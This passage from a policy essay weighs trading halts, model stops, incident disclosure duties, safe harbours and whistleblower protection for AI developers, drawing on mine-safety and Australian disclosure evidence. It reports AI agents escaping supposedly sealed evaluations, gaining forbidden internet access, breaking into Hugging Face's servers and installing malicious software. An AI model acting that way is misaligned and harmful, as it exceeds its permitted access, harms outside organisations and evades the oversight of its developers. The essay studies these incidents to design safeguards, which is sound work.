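Both results may partly reflect the news rather than the halt. Exchanges tend to stop trading when news is unusually surprising or hard to interpret, and such news might have caused turbulence anyway. Matching by the size of the price movement only partly corrects for this. The Australian evidence may also be a poor guide to halts of a day or two. *The Impact of Trading Halts on the Australian Equities Markets* (Lecce) counts 18,245 halted stocks in about 21 months, or nearly 870 a month, while *Too many trading halts leave a negative taste*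 (Featherstone, 2013) gives an average of 110 halts a month. The larger figure probably includes the brief pauses that ASX imposes whenever it receives a price-sensitive announcement.

The way trading restarts after a halt seems to matter. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) found that when shares reopened the same day after only five minutes of quoting prices, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level and the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled. When shares reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, that gap hardly changed and volatility rose much less, though investors had also had a night to think. But *The efficiency of trading halts* (Bacha, Mohd Rasid and Ramlee) found that the length of a halt made little difference in Malaysia between 2000 and 2004.

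Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2017), in *Why can't I trade?*, examined American trading halts of all types from 2012 to 2015 and found a median length of just under seven minutes. A few very long halts raised the average to about 100 minutes. Exchanges halted trading more readily for bad news than for equally large good news, so a developer announcing a safety failure would be more likely to face a halt than one announcing a breakthrough that affected its value as much.

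These studies measure how smoothly prices adjust, but a halt is also meant to stop people trading before they know the news. Suppose investors buy $2 billion of a developer's shares between its discovery of a failure and the announcement. If the news lowers the price by 6 per cent, they overpay by about $120 million, which a halt would have prevented. With a fall of only 0.07 per cent, as in the earlier example of a small chance of disaster, they overpay by $1.4 million. A halt therefore protects investors least when the danger falls mainly on other people.

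### A halt after a model failure

If OpenAI had been listed on ASX, a trading halt could have covered the time between Monday 20 July, when it linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Tuesday, when it published the news. A halt would have been too short for Anthropic, which had identified its models' first three break-ins by Friday 24 July but didn't tell the public until Thursday 30 July. A halt requested during trading that Friday would have expired on Tuesday morning, so Anthropic would have had to request a suspension or publish a short notice before then. Neither company could have kept trading closed until it understood the cause, which took weeks.

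On Nasdaq, an ordinary news halt would have given either company little time to investigate. Companies usually avoid the problem by publishing when the market is closed, but that will become harder. Dunshee (2026) reports that Nasdaq has amended its rules to permit trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

Other companies' shares would keep trading during a halt. *The information content of trading halts* found that when a New York share stopped trading, trading volume rose in the shares of related companies in the same industry. Those shares also became more expensive to trade, because the gap between buying and selling prices widened and each trade moved the price further. If Anthropic's shares stopped trading pending news of a model failure, investors might sell shares in Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, or bet against whichever company they guessed the model had attacked.

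A halt may also penalise a company for reporting promptly, since a rival that hides a similar failure keeps trading. Nasdaq states that a halt does not reflect on the value of the shares, but Featherstone warns that halts can damage valuations and frustrate investors. The effect of a long suspension is more definite in Australia, where a company whose shares are suspended for more than five days over 12 months loses some quick ways of raising money without a prospectus. That would matter to a developer that needs a lot of capital.

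A short trading halt should be workable even for a company worth over a trillion dollars. In October 2012, a printing firm released Google's quarterly results early by mistake, the shares fell about 9 per cent, and Nasdaq halted them for about two and a half hours without lasting harm. A halt of several days would be harder on index funds. A fund would have to value shares that nobody could trade, and if it used an outdated high price, investors who withdrew would gain at the expense of those who stayed. Long-term investors in the fund would gain little from the halt, because they would still own the shares when the price fell.

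### Stopping the model instead

OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and staff stopped the evaluation on 19 July. Halting trading in OpenAI's shares between those dates would not have protected Hugging Face. Hugging Face needed a model stop, which is a temporary pause in a model's training, internal use or public service while the developer finds out what happened.

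Mine safety law is a closer precedent for stopping a model than securities law, because an imminent-danger order closes only the affected part of a mine, and only until the danger has ended. Legislators could design an order to stop a model in the same way, so that it first covers only the task that went wrong and extends to other tasks only if necessary. The time limits in this outline follow those for ASX halts and SEC suspensions.

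| What stops | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, training run or internal task | The model reaches an outside system without permission or gets round its monitoring | Any engineer on call | None | Someone outside the team approves a written account of what the model did |
| All training and internal use of the model | The same behaviour appears in another task, or staff cannot explain it within a day | A named safety officer | Two working days, which a safety authority can extend to ten | The developer repairs its controls and tests them in a sealed environment |
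| The public service | Evidence that customers' use could cause similar harm | The developer, or the authority if the developer refuses | Two working days, which the authority can extend to ten | The developer also tests the model with the safeguards that customers use |

After ten days, the authority should have to persuade a court or an independent panel that the danger continues. Otherwise a temporary stop could become a ban without anyone having to justify it.

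The condition for restarting might have made the most difference at OpenAI. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, which would have triggered a stop under this outline. After the outage in early July, the evaluations resumed before the people leading the response understood what had caused it. If a reviewer outside the team had required a written explanation before they restarted, the evaluations might not have been running on 11 July, though the reviewer could still have accepted a mistaken explanation.

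### What can stop a model now

OpenAI reported in November that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for almost any incident if someone gives the order, but in July OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face breach, roughly 20,000 times as long.

Stopping a job does not undo what the model has already done. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the computers that had run it. A developer also cannot stop copies of a model once it has released the weights for anyone to download, as Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax have done with many of their models.

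Voluntary pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a substantial delay. OpenAI stopped some or all work on its most capable models twice in 2026, but it set the scope, length and restart conditions itself. Anthropic also stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July. Neither company had a legal duty to stop for a set time or to ask an outsider before it resumed.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before doing so, it can evaluate the model and discuss the problem with the developer, and it can accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses risks a fine. Article 93 sets no timetable, so the procedure is better suited to a lasting defect in a product than to an agent that is attacking somebody now. Like the AI Act's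 reporting rules, it would probably not cover an internal research model.

In the United States, a court can order a company to stop harmful conduct, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks court-ordered changes. But a court would rarely act as fast as an incident unfolds. California's SB 53 punishes violations with fines and does not let an agency stop a model. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

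### The objections to stopping a model

That provision took account of the most serious objection, that people may depend on the model. An investor whose trade waits half an hour usually loses little, but a hospital or software company could lose a service it needs to work safely. This is a strong reason not to stop a public service merely because an internal test went wrong. In OpenAI's later tests, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made the models much less likely to attack infrastructure, so the Hugging Face breach alone would not have justified closing ChatGPT. Developers could also keep an earlier model ready as a replacement, if it does not have the same fault.

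False alarms would be common if any engineer could stop a test. Whether this matters depends on what a stop costs. If stopping one test costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of harm when the alarm is genuine, the stop is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 50 is genuine. If stopping a public service costs $200 million, preventing $50 million of harm could never justify it, and preventing $2 billion would justify it only if more than one alarm in ten were genuine. Engineers should therefore be free to stop a single test on weak evidence, but stopping a public service should require much stronger evidence.

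A stop also gives competitors time to catch up. Applying the same rule to every developer in a country would reduce this disadvantage, but foreign rivals could carry on. A two-day stop to one test would hardly affect competition between companies, but a stop of several months might, which is another reason to require the authority to justify every extension.

Defenders may also need the model. A model that is good at breaking into systems can help a victim find the flaw it exploited. Investigators may also need to run it again to learn why it attacked, as Anthropic did before it withdrew its first explanation. A stop should allow supervised use in a sealed environment, and the authority should be able to let named security teams use the model for urgent repairs. These exceptions would need close monitoring, since both OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's began in tests that were supposed to be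 sealed.

Stopping a major public service would often be price-sensitive, so a listed developer might need a trading halt too. An official order to stop a model could also count as a significant regulatory development on Nasdaq's list, even if the failure that prompted the order was not on the list. The company would then have to give Nasdaq ten minutes' notice before announcing the order. Because an agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, the developer should stop the model before it contacts the exchange.

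## Whether a duty on listed companies would make AI safer

Reporting an incident publicly can help the people in danger even if the developer changes nothing afterwards. Supporters of a disclosure duty also hope that managers who must announce failures will try harder to prevent them. Nobody can test this on AI developers yet. The best evidence comes from American mines, whose listed owners have had to include safety records in their company filings since 2010.

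### What happened in American mines

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares about 2,700 mines whose owners file with the SEC to about 23,500 mines whose owners do not. The mine inspectorate, MSHA, already published every mine's violations and injuries on its website, usually posting inspection results within a day. The Dodd-Frank Act required only the owners that file with the SEC to repeat this information in their filings. If safety then improved more at their mines than at the others, the filings are a likely cause, because both groups' records were already public.

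The researchers used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare each mine with its own earlier record, and allowed for changes that affected all mines in the same year. At mines whose owners had to file, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. The injury figure covers deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. One estimate implies about one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

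Several checks make the result fairly convincing, although they cannot rule out every difference between listed and private companies. Minor violations, which companies did not have to disclose, also fell. This suggests that inspectors were not going easier on listed companies, for instance by recording serious violations as minor. There is also evidence against the possibility that listed companies just reacted more strongly to the Upper Big Branch disaster, which led to the law. The two groups responded alike to an earlier disaster, in 2006, after which Congress passed a safety law covering all mines, and their records followed similar trends before 2010. Listed companies also did not start selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners.

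Company filings made a difference even though they repeated public information. The MSHA website was hard to use, since it often named a subsidiary as a mine's owner and did not link it to the listed parent. The filings added up the violations for each parent, and the paper calls such filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Senior managers also had to certify the reports, so they had to look at the safety figures every quarter.

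Investors seem to have noticed too. When a company filed a Form 8-K about an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent over two days, relative to the market. Among companies that filed more than once, the average fall after the first filing was 2.02 per cent. Before 2010, when the orders appeared only on the MSHA website, share prices did not detectably react within five days. In quarters with such a filing, mutual funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut their holdings by 15.7 per cent more than other funds did. Some of these results only just pass a lenient statistical test, but they suggest that some investors dislike owning a dangerous company even when the danger costs them little. A calculation of expected losses leaves out that dislike.

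### How far the result carries over to AI

The mining companies were repeating an inspector's findings, so they had little to gain from omitting any. An AI developer would usually be reporting on itself. Outsiders would learn more from its filings than they did from the mine filings, which could put more pressure on managers, but the developer could also hide a failure much more easily. The mine study cannot show which effect would be larger, because it measured only the effect of publicizing known facts more widely.

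Mines also produce a steady supply of comparable figures. The average company in the study owned 24 mines, all regularly inspected, so investors could see whether a company was improving or doing worse than its competitors. An AI developer, by contrast, might have two or three serious incidents in a year, each different from the last.

The study supports regular safety tables at least as strongly as urgent announcements. Three-quarters of the companies never had to file an urgent Form 8-K about a mine, and the study does not separate the effect of those filings on injuries and violations from the effect of the periodic reports. A developer could publish a similar table each quarter, listing how many of its tests it monitored, how often a model got past a boundary and how long staff took to notice. These figures would be useful even in a quarter without a serious incident, provided every developer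 counted the same way.

Investors would probably put more pressure on some developers than on others. Share prices fell by an average of 0.77 per cent after filings about coal mines, but the researchers found no clear reaction to filings about other mines. Reactions were generally stronger for companies whose main business was mining. Anthropic is more like a coal company because it sells little besides AI, while Alphabet and Microsoft are more like Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that owned several mines through an electricity business.

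As safety improved, coal miners at the affected companies produced 7.1 per cent less per hour relative to other miners, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the benefits were worth the costs. Most mining companies could survive such a loss of productivity, but an AI developer might be less willing to accept a 7 per cent slowdown in research if it thought an unlisted rival would overtake it.

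### What happened when Australia eased liability

Liability for bad disclosure may make companies more careful, but it may also make them say less. Australia has partly tested this by reducing the liability without changing the duty to disclose. In May 2020 the government temporarily protected companies from civil liability unless they knew the information would affect their share price, or were reckless or negligent about whether it would. It worried that companies would stop making forecasts during the pandemic if shareholders could sue over every forecast that went wrong.

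When the government extended the relief in September, the Australian Treasury's *Extension of temporary changes to continuous disclosure provisions for companies and officers* (2020) reported that companies had made more material announcements than in the same period of 2019. It gave no figures, and companies had more to announce because of the pandemic. *COVID-19-related announcements in a continuous disclosure environment* (2024) examines why companies made pandemic announcements and withdrew earnings forecasts between January and September 2020, but does not isolate the effect of the relief.

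Parliament made the change permanent in 2021 and required an independent review. Kevin Lewis, a former chief compliance officer of ASX who had written its guidance on continuous disclosure, conducted the review. He concluded in the Australian Treasury's *Report of the independent review of the changes to the continuous disclosure* (2024) that two years was too short to tell whether disclosure had become better or worse.

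The people he consulted disagreed, often in line with their interests. The Business Council of Australia said companies were giving fuller and less cautious forecasts, and supplied supporting data. Ownership Matters, which advises shareholders, saw no increase in forecasts and said lockdowns and rising interest rates would have made any effect hard to isolate. A committee of business lawyers thought companies had kept their practices the same, because the duty had not changed and negligence was fairly easy to prove.

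The number of lawsuits was also inconclusive. A law firm counted 13 class actions by investors in the year to June 2020, then 8, 13 and 14 in the next three years. Lewis thought these figures covered too short a period and too many kinds of claim to show a pattern. He gave more weight to the expectations of the lawyers and funders who bring such cases, most of whom expected to bring roughly as many as before. One reason is that claimants usually see a company's internal documents only after they sue, so they can't know in advance how hard it will be to prove fault.

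Lewis found that the reform had made enforcement harder for the corporate regulator, ASIC, because ASIC now had to prove fault. He recommended removing this requirement for ASIC and keeping it for private claimants. The government accepted both recommendations in August 2024, according to *Government retains continuous disclosure reforms for private litigation*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, which had campaigned to keep the protection against private suits.

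This evidence does not show that companies withheld useful information from investors because they feared lawsuits, or that they disclosed more of it when that fear was reduced. It is also mostly about earnings forecasts, which are voluntary. A developer would have to report a break-in, though fear of lawsuits might still make its report shorter and vaguer.

Lewis's division between public and private enforcement would suit an AI duty. A safety regulator should be able to fine a developer for a late report without proving its state of mind, while investors who want damages should have to prove fault. ASIC can already issue an infringement notice of up to A$100,000 without proving fault, but if the company refuses to pay, ASIC has to go to court.

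Private suits are also a poor way to punish the people responsible. An Australian parliamentary committee argued in 2020 that the company usually pays, so its current shareholders bear the cost of compensating others. In an AI case, none of that money would go to the organisation that the model attacked. It would be better to make senior officers personally liable. Hanrahan (2021), in *Companies after Covid*, describes a defence in the Australian reform for officers who took all reasonable steps to ensure that the company complied and reasonably believed that it was complying. Under a similar rule, an AI executive who set up proper monitoring and a clear way to report alerts would probably not be liable for an honest mistake.

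The defence should not reward executives for staying uninformed. Woodsford's *Public Submission to the Treasury* (2024) warns that the fault element encourages less scrupulous officers to avoid learning about bad news. Woodsford funds shareholder lawsuits, so it has an interest in broad liability, but AI developers could be similarly tempted to avoid monitoring their models.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

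Critics of AI reporting make a similar argument about liability. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wants a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and could choose whether to report near misses. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that sweeping requirements can burden companies without producing much useful information. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also thinks such a policy would be hard to pass because reporting could lead to lawsuits.

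Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that a well-designed system would reduce the legal risk. A company that is sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents, learning from others' reports and making improvements is good evidence of that.

Which of them is right depends largely on what the company does after it reports. Suppose a developer reports in May that its agents have reached the internet. If it then closes the gap and a different failure causes harm in July, the report helps its defence, but if it leaves the gap open, the report proves that it knew of the danger. Even a detailed public account does not prevent a lawsuit, as California's case against OpenAI shows.

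Thierer's worry about useless information applies more to a broad list of incidents than to a short one, but his focus on critical incidents could be too narrow. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and probably did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the Future Society's plan.

A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions, could reduce what a company risks by reporting promptly. It might spare a developer the fine for the incident itself if the developer reports on time and repairs the fault. It should not prevent victims from suing over the harm. Legislators could also stop claimants from using the notice itself as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. American accident law has a precedent in its treatment of the National Transportation Safety Board's published accident reports,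 which claimants may not use as evidence in suits for damages. Courts do admit factual reports by the board's investigators.

A safe harbour works best together with penalties and a good chance of detection. Suppose a developer knows about a failure. Publishing it would cost $60 million in lost business and legal fees, and if the developer hides it, it has a one-in-five chance of becoming public. Hiding the failure costs, on average, one-fifth of the $60 million plus one-fifth of any fine for concealment. The fine must therefore exceed $240 million for publishing to cost less than hiding. The table shows how that figure changes if a safe harbour saves companies that publish $20 million, or if hidden failures become public half the time.

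| | One in five hidden failures comes out | One in two comes out |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $240 million | $60 million |
| Safe harbour worth $20 million | $140 million | $20 million |

The figures are invented, but California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too low in all four cases. Better detection helps more than the safe harbour does, and the developer's own staff are the most likely to reveal a hidden failure.

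### Protection for staff who report

American securities law gives staff unusually strong reasons to report breaches. If a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report a breach of an SEC rule, including to their own managers. The Dodd-Frank Act provides stronger remedies against retaliation, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held that these cover only people who have reported to the SEC.

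An engineer who knew of a hidden model failure would currently have trouble using securities whistleblower laws, because the failure may not break any securities rule. The engineer would have to point to something like a misleading statement to investors. If Form 8-K had an item for AI incidents, failing to file would itself be a breach, so the engineer could qualify for both protection and a reward. This is one of the better reasons to put the duty in securities law, since most safety laws offer no comparable reward.

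California's SB 53 also bans retaliation and covers private developers as well as listed ones. However, it mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an on-call engineer who sees a strange alert might not qualify. Anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, should have the same protection, because the first person to notice a failure is often not on the safety team. They should also be able to report to an authority that can handle dangerous technical details, so that going to the press is not their only way to raise the problem.

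### Developers outside the stock market

None of the securities rules on reporting incidents would bind OpenAI while it remains private. The company was worth $852 billion when it announced its confidential filing in June, according to CBS News. Allmendinger and colleagues' data link OpenAI to more AI incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet. That partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how often journalists write about it, but a duty that excluded OpenAI would still miss a large share of the publicly recorded incidents, as well as the worst known break-in.

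A duty on listed companies would also miss smaller private developers, which at the end of 2025 included Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China and Safe Superintelligence in the United States. An American rule would not cover most foreign developers even if they were listed in their home countries. Even foreign companies listed in the United States generally do not file Form 8-K, as mine owners' experience showed.

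A new duty could also make developers more reluctant to list. OpenAI had already said that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. The Australian review asked whether looser liability rules helped attract new listings. Only four respondents answered, and they offered opinions rather than data. Business and legal groups thought that reversing the reform could drive companies away. ASX agreed about private lawsuits, but it thought that stronger powers for ASIC would attract listings because companies benefit from a market that investors trust.

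An incident rule alone would probably not stop a large developer from listing. Anthropic's listing raised far more money than it would cost to write a few incident reports. But a developer that expected to file an embarrassing report might delay its listing until the worst news had passed, and one that could raise enough money privately might never list.

### Three ways to close the gap

Congress could make more private companies report to the SEC. A private American company generally must do so once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Staff who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund that pools money from many investors usually counts as one shareholder. Until 2012 the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. Companies could easily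 evade a lower shareholder limit by using pooled funds. A test based on revenue or value would be harder to avoid and would certainly cover OpenAI.

But a company that crossed the threshold would have to file full financial reports, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A small laboratory with a dangerous model might stay below the threshold. The benefits could also be smaller than in mining. Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies, because stock market pressure probably caused part of the improvement.

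The second option is to attach the duty to the model. The state AI laws already do this by covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whoever owns the developer. A public reporting duty could use the same threshold and, like those laws, cover unreleased models. It would apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the country, though a developer with no business there could ignore it. The threshold would need regular revision. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only about 10²⁵ two years later and would fall below the threshold. Legislators could reduce this problem by adding a test of what the model can do.

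The third option is to use both systems. Every developer above the model threshold would send a notice to a public register run by a safety authority, and listed developers would also file it with their exchange or the SEC.

| | More private companies report to the SEC | Duty based on the model | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers OpenAI while private | Yes, with a test of size | Yes | Yes |
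| Covers a small laboratory with a powerful model | Probably not | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold |
| Covers foreign developers | Few of them | Those that offer models in the country | Those that offer models in the country, and some listed there |
| Uses pressure from the stock market | Weakly | Only if investors read the register | Yes, for listed developers |

American mines already have this combination of a public register and a company filing. The mines that Christensen and colleagues used for comparison had only the register, so their results suggest that adding the filing improves safety further. The evidence for this option is better than for either of the others, although AI has no inspectorate like MSHA to produce the records.

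Using both systems would also weaken the incentive to stay private, because a developer would have to report its incidents publicly either way. Listing would add only a second copy of each report, for investors, and the liability that goes with it. The two copies should use the same wording, since any difference could give investors grounds to sue, and should appear at the same time, so that nobody can trade on the first before the market has seen the second.
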